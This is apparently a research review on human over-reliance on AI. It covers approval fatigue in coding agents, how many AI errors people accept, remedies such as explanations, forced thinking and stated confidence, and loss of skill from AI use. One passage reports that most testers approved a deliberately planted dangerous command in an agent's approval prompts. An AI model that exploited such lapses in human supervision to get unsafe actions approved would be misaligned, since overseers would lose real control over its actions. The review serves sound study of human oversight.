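Participants in these experiments worked for an hour or two, while Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how supervision differs with experience. The share of sessions with full automatic approval, about 20% among new users, rises to more than 40% among those with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who have had around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of the agent's work between one user message and the next.)

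Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the interruption rate does not show how well they watch. Someone who approves every action has less need to interrupt. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions also chose to keep using the product, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

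Interruptions are only a small part of how people resist an agent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from open-source programmers who had agreed to share their records. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns, and in another 45.7% they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. A language model classified the turns. These users did not accept everything, but the figures don't measure how many errors they missed.

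Approval prompts are a weaker form of supervision. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar action, but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate does not by itself prove that users are careless. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

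To test approval prompts directly, Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary one in an approval request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These results resemble the low detection of rare targets in visual search and fit the approval fatigue described earlier.

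These figures warrant caution. Anthropic published them to support its decision to make auto mode the default. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where they had no files of their own to lose. Those who had seen 50 prompts may have approved quickly from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline.

People let through 46% of the wrong answers in the web study, 61% of the silent errors in code and 86% of the dangerous commands. In the advice experiments described earlier, radiologists reading knee scans let through 34% of errors, and people judging used-car prices let through 56% to 65%. The ranges overlap, so we can't predict how many errors someone will accept just from knowing that she is supervising an agent. The number seems to depend at least as much on what she has to inspect and how often.

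### What people choose to hand over

Delegation starts with deciding whether to give the AI the task at all. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied how people form the beliefs behind that decision. Its 240 participants used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI had a different fixed accuracy on each task. Participants repeatedly estimated its accuracy and chose whether to accept its output or act on their own.

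People changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as the evidence justified. The standard for comparison was Bayes' rule, which combines a starting belief with new evidence. If someone's starting belief has mean m and carries as much weight as n observations, then after seeing k right answers in N attempts, her estimate should be

(mn + k) / (n + N)

If a user starts with an estimate that the AI is right 60% of the time, gives that estimate the weight of ten observations, and then sees ten right answers in a row, her estimate should rise to 80%, since (6 + 10)/20 = 0.8. If she updated at half the proper rate, it would rise only to 70%.

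Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. When a participant's final estimate on one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate on the next was 3 to 4 points higher. People who had just seen the AI correct grammar well would therefore expect more from its travel plans, whether or not it was good at them. People's choices depended mainly on these beliefs, and less on confidence in their own ability. This suggests that after an update, users may be slow to notice whether an AI has become better or worse at a particular task.

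However, what Biswas and colleagues call delegation is close to taking advice, because participants chose whether to accept individual outputs. Someone who hands over a whole category of work gets less evidence. If she seldom learns how the tasks turn out, k and N hardly change, and her belief can stay wrong for much longer.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults about whole tasks an agent might do for them. The survey had 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, and each person judged one from each area. People were more willing to automate communication and travel tasks than tasks involving mental health, physical health or professional work. They wanted more automation when they trusted the agent, had used AI for the same task or expected to save money, and less when they thought they would miss the satisfaction of doing the task.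 Many wanted the agent to do much of the work while they stayed involved or made the final decision.

These are stated preferences, and behaviour may differ. Someone may want to keep the final decision and still approve a dangerous command after seeing 50 harmless ones. But preferences do affect which errors go unseen. If people delegate travel bookings and keep medical decisions, the errors nobody inspects will mostly cost money, and a high acceptance rate for those errors would be less worrying than the same rate for errors in medical advice.

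### Measuring errors that nobody inspects

In an advice experiment, each case has a known answer and a recorded decision, so researchers can calculate how often people accept the AI's errors. With delegation, people often make no decision that researchers could record. The acceptance rate is then 100% by default, whether the person was careless or sensibly delegated a task the AI almost never gets wrong.

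It is also hard to define a single wrong output. An agent may take 50 steps, make a mistake in the tenth and correct it in the twelfth. People can change their standards during the task. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted all of a website's tuna appetisers, noticed that the agent had found only five of the six, and decided that was good enough. A strict scorer would count this as an accepted error, even though the result met the participant's revised standard.

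One alternative is to judge the decision to delegate instead of each output. Suppose the AI is right with probability a, and the best alternative arrangement, such as a clerk reviewing every case, is right with probability h but costs k more per case. If an error costs L, delegating is a mistake when

(h − a)L > k

If an AI is right 95% of the time and a clerk's review would raise that to 98%, delegating without review is a mistake only if an average error costs more than about 33 times as much as the review. If a better AI is right 97% of the time and review still gives 98%, the threshold rises to 100 times. Under this standard, over-reliance still means that the person could have done better, but she need not have seen the error. The standard is strategy-graded, in Fok and Weld's terms, so a rare failure that she had no good reason to expect would not count against her.

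To use this rule, an organisation has to estimate how often delegated work is wrong, which it can do by auditing a random sample. If the billing department from the earlier example delegates 600 complaints, audits 60 and finds three errors, its best estimate is 5%, or 30 errors in total. But with a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%, or from 6 to 84 errors. The error rate is harder to estimate when the AI is better. If the rate were 1%, an audit of 60 cases would find no errors 55% of the time. The department would have to audit about 300 cases and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%.

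Records of what later happens to an agent's work can cover far more cases. Baumann and colleagues found that about 59% of the code agents wrote ended up in the versions programmers saved. The share was 65% in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the saved code and 56% where people and agents both contributed. They note that a higher share could mean the agent's code was better or people examined it less, so they also used an automatic scanner to count security weaknesses. Code from sessions where the agent wrote virtually everything had about 3.8 times as many weaknesses per saved line as code people wrote themselves, and 3.2 times as many as code they wrote jointly with the agent.

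People kept more of the agent's code in the sessions where the saved code was less secure, which is what we would expect if they examined it less. But programmers may also leave more to an agent on hobby projects where security hardly matters. A scanner finds only the kinds of weakness it can recognise, and most delegated work outside programming has no equivalent tool.

Audits depend on someone recognising the errors. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers even though checking was their only job. An auditor who reads only the agent's account of a refund could easily miss an error too. Comparing the refund with the customer's bank records would be a much better test, because the agent did not write those records.

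## Whether remedies tested on earlier systems still work

Designers have tried to reduce over-reliance by explaining the AI's answers, making people think before they see those answers, and having the AI state its confidence. Researchers mostly tested these remedies on advisors that were wrong in 16% to 50% of cases. When errors are that common, a remedy can make people reject some right answers and still improve their overall accuracy. With a better AI, most of the answers a remedy leads people to doubt are right, so the remedy could help them catch the same share of errors as before and still lower their overall accuracy.

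### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to help people notice when the AI has reasoned badly. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues described earlier, explanations often made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The explanations highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's verdict on beer and book reviews, and gave a short argument written by a person for law-school admission questions. None of these explanations made people significantly more accurate than seeing only the AI's answer and its confidence did. Another version also explained the AI's second-choice answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less in those cases but did not get significantly more answers right, perhaps because they doubted the AI's answer without knowing a better one.

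The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI misjudged one, explaining its answer raised people's accuracy by 5%, while similar explanations of wrong answers lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and law questions. Most people could judge those book reviews correctly on their own. They also learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes and come to trust it less. So even in the original experiments, the effect of explanations seems to have depended on what kinds of mistakes the AI made.

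In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that checking the explanations in earlier experiments often took about as much effort as doing the task. They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against the value of a right answer. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time.

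Drawing the AI's path on the maze reduced over-reliance in large mazes, which are tedious to solve by hand, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Writing the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") worked no better than giving no explanation. When the drawn path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. Raising the bonus for each solved maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

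Whenever the AI was wrong in these mazes, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the explanation would see the error. A language model, however, can give a fluent, consistent explanation for a wrong answer. Making answers easier to check may well reduce over-reliance on new models too, but a particular kind of explanation may not make their errors easier to find.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 participants to check facts that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model. The table's shares of wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected are calculated from the reported totals, and its last row assumes that those shares would stay the same with a better AI.

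| | Full article | Three passages | AI-written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| All answers accepted | 72% | 65% | 87% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Correct judgments | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Correct judgments with a 97%-accurate AI | 90% | 84% | 96% |

People who read AI-written explanations accepted more than twice as many errors as people with the full article, but their overall accuracy was not significantly lower because they rejected very few right answers. With a 97%-accurate AI, people with explanations would make the most correct judgments but would miss about 18 errors in 1,000 answers, compared with eight for people with the full article and six for people with passages. The best format would therefore depend on how much harm a missed error does. The gap in accuracy might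 be smaller than the table suggests, since people would probably reject fewer right answers from a better AI.

The errors in this experiment were artificial. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, extracted every fact correctly, so the researchers had it invent plausible wrong answers. They then had the same model justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check it. This gave participants some reason to treat the explanation as an independent check, which may have made them accept more errors. But the model sometimes explained why a planted answer was wrong instead of justifying it, and it might do that less often with its own mistakes.

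Explanations look better in the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, where experiments with explanations showed greater augmentation (p = 0.002). But augmentation compares people with AI to people without it, so it can rise while people accept more errors. Suppose an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and people accept 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. They will be right 77% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5). If explanations raise those acceptance rates to 90% and 70%, people will be right 84% of the time. If unaided people score 60%, augmentation grows from 17 to 24 points even though over-reliance has worsened.

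The link in the meta-analysis is also exploratory, and experiments with explanations may differ from the others in ways that affect augmentation.

### Making people think first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing", which interrupts people before they can accept an answer automatically. The 199 participants looked at photos of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates.

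When people chose which ingredient to remove, they accepted 48% of the AI's errors with forcing, compared with 64% without it. Forcing raised their accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong from 8% to 27%, but people without AI scored 49% on the same cases. Across all cases, accuracy was 57% with forcing and 56% without it, which was not a significant difference.

These averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered people's accuracy from about 72% to 67%. If this loss and the gain when the AI was wrong both stayed the same size, forcing would raise overall accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. With a 97%-accurate AI, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about four percentage points. The estimated loss is rough, but with an AI that accurate, even a much smaller loss would outweigh the gain from catching its errors.

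Forcing also takes the same time on every case, however rare errors become. If a 30-second wait worked as well as these designs did on average, correcting one more error would take a little over ten minutes of waiting with an AI that errs on 25% of cases, and more than four hours with one that errs on 1%.

Users may also dislike being made to think. Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the average differences were small. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but did not trust them significantly less or want to use them significantly less often. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their share of fully correct answers, which had to include the best replacement ingredient, from 2% to 11%. For everyone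 else, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant increase.

Later results are mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in an experiment where 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry, particularly among people who get less enjoyment from effortful thinking. In another experiment, showing people part of the AI's solution made them rely less on wrong answers than showing no explanation, but showing the whole solution worked better. That fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' account if a complete solution is easier to check than a partial one.

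In the standard advice experiment, people answer before they see the advice, as they did in one of the designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested. Much of the older evidence on advisors therefore already includes a form of this remedy. If the remedy works, people who see the AI's answer straight away, as chatbot users usually do, may accept more errors than those experiments suggest.

### Stated uncertainty

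An AI can also tell people which answers to doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". If such phrases match the AI's accuracy, people can save their effort for the doubtful answers.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. The AI was right on half the questions. Some participants saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", in half of its answers. They agreed with the AI less and gave more right answers than participants who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

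The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so the hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They probably helped by making people less willing to follow an AI that was no better than a coin toss. Participants could use other sources, which were a better option. If a 97%-accurate AI hedged half of 1,000 answers at random, about 485 of the hedged answers would be right and 15 wrong. Caution would then be mostly unnecessary, and it would do harm if people replaced right answers with wrong ones.

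In nine studies with 450 people, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of a phrase also depends on its context (*REL-A.I.*). An earlier version, *Rel-A.I.* (2024), describes three experiments with 50 people each. Participants saw a question and only the opening words of the AI's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's". They could rely on the hidden answer, winning points if it was right and losing them if it was wrong, or choose to look up the answer later for no points.

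People relied on answers with moderately confident phrases about five percentage points more often when the AI usually sounded hesitant than when it usually sounded certain. An update that made the model sound certain more often could therefore make people rely less on answers with "I'm pretty sure", even if those answers were as accurate as before. People also relied on the same phrases more for mathematics than for law, religion or philosophy.

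The 2025 abstract contains the much-quoted claim that polite openings such as "I'm happy to help!" make people see a model as more competent and rely on it 30% more. But in the 2024 version, greetings raised reliance by only 1.7% on average, and the 30% gap was between people who differed in how competent they thought the AI was. Participants in those three experiments never saw the AI's answers, so the results show how wording affects willingness to rely on AI, but not how many visible errors people accept.

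The 2025 experiment *Beyond Accuracy* tested how much a more informative signal helps. Its 110 participants watched moving dots and judged which of four colours was most common. They then saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence and could change their own answer. They found out the right answer after each trial, so they could learn what the AI's confidence meant.

The researchers measured the quality of the signal by its AUC, the probability that the AI is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. With AIs that were each right 66% of the time, people's final accuracy rose from 67% at an AUC of 0.5 to 78% at 0.99. People also reached 78% with an AI that was right only 55% of the time but had an AUC of 0.99.

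The paper also derives how well an ideal user could do by following the AI only when its confidence is high enough. If θ is the AI's accuracy and h the person's, then

joint accuracy = θ[1 − Φ(r)] + h[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)]

The first term covers cases where the AI is right and the person follows it, and the second covers cases where she rejects the AI's answer and her own is right. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC), and r = [logit(h) − logit(θ)]/d − d/2, where logit(x) = ln[x/(1 − x)]. The last two columns of the table show the formula's results for a person who is right 55% of the time.

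| AUC | Observed, 66%-accurate AI | Ideal user, 66%-accurate AI | Ideal user, 97%-accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 67% | 66.0% | 97.0% |
| 0.76 | 69% | 70.6% | 97.0% |
| 0.89 | 73% | 75.8% | 97.1% |
| 0.99 | 78% | 82.4% | 98.0% |

This remedy needs a much better signal to help when the AI is better. A signal with an AUC of 0.76 adds almost five percentage points with the weaker AI but practically nothing with the stronger one, because the stronger AI's confidence is almost never low enough that the person's own answer is more likely to be right. A nearly perfect signal still removes about a third of the stronger AI's errors. The formula also assumes that the person is right as often on the AI's errors as on other cases, which is optimistic because people and AI often fail on the same questions.

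It is uncertain whether new models provide one. *Beyond Accuracy* tested 102 variants of older open models on a reading test and found that more accurate models usually had better AUCs (correlation 0.84). The newer results described above, for agents on GAIA and for GPT-5-mini on questions about deception, are less encouraging.

Showing users the model's stated confidence depends on the model more than the other remedies do. The model generates that confidence, so an update can change both how well it tracks errors and how people interpret it. By contrast, a source passage contains the same evidence whichever model wrote the answer, and a 30-second wait is the same length with any model.

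### Cheaper checks and better signals

Source passages and drawn maze paths make checking easier. That should remain useful as models change, but it may not be enough. For the reviewer in the earlier example, checking a 97%-accurate AI was worth −1.67. Even if checking took no effort, it would be worth −0.67, because she would spoil more right answers than she fixed wrong ones. Suppose a better display let her fix 90% of errors instead of half and spoil 1% of right answers instead of 5%, with the effort of each check counted as 0.1. A check would then be worth about +0.25.

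The best checks therefore have to show conclusively whether an answer is right, as the blue path did in the maze. The three passages in the experiment by Irons and colleagues saved time, but people rejected 16% of right answers, perhaps because the passages sometimes left out the necessary evidence. The new display for agents' work described in the previous section also made reviewers faster but did not help them catch more errors.

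AI-written explanations depend partly on the model's own signals. They save reading time, but they help people catch an error only if they reveal the flaw rather than explain it away. Forced thinking doesn't use the model's signals or reduce the effort of checking. It makes people take time before they can accept an answer, and the benefit depends on how good their own judgment is compared with the AI's.

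Confidence signals and quick checks could work well together. If a model's confidence reliably picked out 30 doubtful answers in 1,000, a person could compare those 30 with their sources and skip the rest. But she would miss any errors the model was confident about. If an update made the model's confidence less informative, more errors would fall among the 970 answers she never checks, and checking the other 30, however carefully, would not reveal the change.

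## Whether loss of skill and persistence depends on AI errors

People over-rely on AI when they accept its wrong answers, but they can also lose skill and persistence by accepting right ones. Someone who copies a correct solution gets less practice than someone who works it out, much as Bainbridge's operators lost practice at running the plant. A better error profile would not necessarily remove this harm, and could increase it by giving people less reason to work on their own. Losing skill and persistence can also increase over-reliance, because people need both to catch the errors that remain.

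### Practice with an AI that is always right

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. Two used fraction problems and the third used reading comprehension questions. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar for most of the session and others worked alone. In the fraction experiments, the researchers gave the AI each solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do unaided.

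The table shows how people did on those three problems. Cohen's d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations.

| | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved, after using AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved, never had AI | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Cohen's d for solving | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.42 |
| Skipped, after using AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
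| Skipped, never had AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |
| Cohen's d for skipping | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could reach three by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing participants before the AI was available. People who had used AI still solved fewer problems, but the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

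Skipped problems counted as unsolved, so giving up more often could explain up to about half the gap in each experiment. Participants earned the same whether they solved a problem or skipped it, and people with more at stake might persist longer. The rest of the gap may reflect missed practice more than lost ability. The control group in the second experiment had just worked through 11 fraction problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, while many people in the AI group had copied their answers from the AI. The experiments also can't show how long the effect lasts, because the test came immediately after participants lost access to the AI.

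The loss of skill and persistence occurred mainly among people who asked the AI for direct solutions. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mostly used it this way, and they solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had AI. The 12% who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89%.

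People chose how to use the AI, so that choice may not have caused these differences. The non-users did better than even the control group, which suggests that they were already more able or more motivated, although the groups had similar scores on the easy problems at the start. The randomized comparison, in which the average loss was six percentage points, gives a rough check. If the AI harmed only the 61% who asked for solutions, they lost about ten points on average, which is close to the 12-point gap between them and the control group.

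Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up sooner. Getting answers in seconds may make unaided work feel slower and harder, and people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Neither reason depends on the AI making mistakes, and a faster and more reliable model might even strengthen the first effect.

### How much help people get and what they do with it

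In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) also kept the AI's accuracy at 100% but varied how much it revealed. Their 132 participants worked on puzzles in which they used logical clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to a simulated AI, then alone again. One version of the AI revealed the position of one object, and the other revealed the positions of three. Participants could ask the AI once per puzzle, which reduced their score by a fifth of a point if they solved it.

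The less informative AI did more harm. People did no better than the control group while they had it and somewhat worse afterwards, though the later difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). People with the more informative AI did better than the control group while they had it and, on average, about as well afterwards. Wu and colleagues suspect that a single position, which sometimes repeated what the clues already showed, interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier.

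The gap between stronger and weaker participants was wider after access to the more informative AI, which the average does not show. Without AI, people who started in the upper half placed 4.8 objects correctly per minute in the last phase, and those who started in the lower half placed 3.4. After access to the more informative AI, the figures were 5.2 and 2.6. The weaker participants had asked for help on 37% of puzzles and the stronger ones on 22%. Each of these groups had only about 20 people, so the wider gap could be partly due to chance.

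Wu and colleagues also compared people who used either AI on more than 40% of puzzles with non-users who had similar starting scores. In the last phase, these heavy users placed 4.2 of the six objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle, while the non-users placed 5.0 correctly and took 78 seconds. Lighter users did about as well as similar non-users. However, people with similar starting scores may still have differed in motivation.

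The puzzle AI never revealed more than half the order and charged for each request, so people still had work to do. This may explain why these results differ from those of Liu and colleagues, whose AI gave the fullest help possible and still did harm. In a similar puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people asked for help more often when it cost less. Those who asked for help did worse after it ended, and their scores with AI overstated their skill. An employer who judges staff by their AI-assisted work could overestimate them in the same way.

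AI access can also improve what people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI, mostly GPT-4o, scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on a test they took without AI immediately afterwards. A week later they were ahead by 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations), though that result was less certain (p = 0.068). The average effect in 14 other studies was also positive, at 0.19 standard deviations.

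Both groups spent about the same time on the task, so AI changed what students did with their time more than how long they studied. When people can finish early, AI may reduce the time they spend practising. How students used the AI also seemed to matter. Most users asked it to explain things, and they stayed ahead a week later. The few who had it write for them submitted much better essays at first, but the advantage had vanished by the second session. Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments that randomly steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI, which gives better evidence than comparing people who chose for themselves. In four of them, steering learners away from having the AI do the work raised their later unaided scores.

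AI errors seem neither necessary nor sufficient for loss of skill and persistence. People did worse after using an AI that was always right, and students learned more with GPT-4o, even though it can be wrong.

No published experiment seems to have given some people a weaker model and others a stronger one, then tested both groups without AI. The studies that Contractor and Reyes discuss compare AI with no AI, with another kind of teaching, or with a different way of using the same tool. Wu and colleagues come closest, but they varied how much a simulated AI revealed, not how capable it was.

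Comparing separate studies also doesn't show whether better models cause larger or smaller losses. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with GPT-4 did 48% better during practice but 17% worse on a later exam without it. On the same relative scale, people in Liu and colleagues' three experiments did 23%, 8% and 15% worse after using the newer GPT-5, so the losses were not consistently larger or smaller. The comparison is also limited because Liu and colleagues studied adults who practised for minutes. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* follows a learning platform for eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. Models improved over that period, but students' use of AI also changed, so a trend in the data would not isolate the effect of better models.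 A stronger model could plausibly do more harm by completing more of people's work, or less harm by explaining it better.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence from working professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres began using an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it on some days and not on others.

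In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. The AI was off during the later examinations, so the doctors could not have been following its mistakes.

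The doctors may have become less attentive or less skilled, but the study can't rule out other causes, because it compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never got AI. The centres also became much busier after Poland suspended its screening programme, with 1,382 examinations in the second period compared with 795 in the first. Busy doctors may look less carefully, and the study had no data on how long each inspection took. Detection rates fell furthest at the centres where they were highest at the start, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, although these were rare enough that a moderate change would have been hard to see.

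A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
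|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. But the margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The studies also differed in that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once the AI is gone. A temporary decline would fit a change in attention better than a lasting loss of skill.

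Doctors who learn with AI from the start may not lose skill either. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees taught with AI detection later performed better on measures of colonoscopy quality, though the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists.

### If the AI is always available

One reply to this evidence is that unaided performance no longer matters much if the AI is better than people and always available. Testing people without it would then be like testing drivers without satellite navigation. In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), the information scientist Kevin Crowston says he hopes people will think about which skills they want to keep and which they are willing to outsource.

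For simple tasks, the reply has some force. In the second fraction experiment, people solved 77% of the final problems if they had never had AI and 71% if they had. Suppose these figures held over time and people could copy a right answer whenever AI was available. If it was available for a share v of problems, they would do better overall with AI when

v + 0.71(1 − v) > 0.77

This holds once v exceeds about 21%, meaning the AI is available for just over a fifth of the problems. Liu and colleagues object that fractions are worth mastering because algebra builds on them, so the harm could appear in later work that this calculation leaves out. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) points out that in other activities, such as rehabilitation, human skill is itself the goal.

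The Polish study fits the reply less well, because the AI did not clearly make up for the decline. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of examinations without AI and 25.3% with it. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% was not statistically significant. Comparing only the later examinations would suggest that AI improved detection. Budzyń and colleagues point out that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit in this way, if using AI on some patients made doctors worse at examining the others. The same problem could inflate estimates of augmentation.

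The reply is weakest where people must still judge the AI's work. *Ontological deskilling* describes accounts in which doctors move from doing a task to monitoring a system that does it, and so lose practice. But monitoring may require much of the same knowledge as doing the task. Lenharo describes an Anthropic trial in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, which programmers must do when an AI writes the code. Advanced programmers were far better than beginners at fixing the silent errors described earlier, so programmers who never become advanced may be much worse at catching an AI's errors.

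Skill loss is most dangerous in jobs where people are now good at catching AI errors. Suppose a new model makes half as many errors as the old one. More errors then get through only if the share the reviewer misses more than doubles. If she used to catch 90% of errors, this happens when she catches less than 80%, a fairly small loss of skill. If she used to catch 50%, it can't happen, because even if she caught nothing, the same number of errors would get through as before.

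People can sometimes check an AI's answer without the skill they have lost. A person who has forgotten how to solve an equation can still substitute the answer and see whether it works. But a doctor who no longer recognises a flat growth has no similar way to check the AI during the examination.

Even a system that needs no checking can become unavailable. Lenharo also reports a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system, not based on AI, for more than a decade. By the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. An employer who plans to rely on AI in the same way could have staff occasionally do some of the work without it, which would also show how much they had forgotten.

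## How to test whether a finding survives a new model

AI studies are often published after newer versions of the models they tested have been released. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, checked 40 studies that came out between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old when the study came out (395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints). In 35 studies, at least one tested model already had a public successor from the same family, and only three studies clearly reran any tests on a successor.

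Iacono picked the 40 studies by hand to cover a wide range of tasks, so these figures don't show how common such delays are in AI research, let alone in research on over-reliance. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched more systematically and found 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. For 12,668 of these, they could use a general index of capability to compare the models tested with the best public model at the time of testing. The median paper's models were about 10 points behind, and this gap grew by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about 8 points behind Claude Opus 4.5.

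The true gap may be smaller. Only 18% of the full-text papers reported when the researchers ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the other dates. Among 746 papers that reported a date, the median gap was 3.5 points. Either the estimates exaggerate the gap, or researchers who report dates tend to use newer models. About half of the abstracts also drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested.

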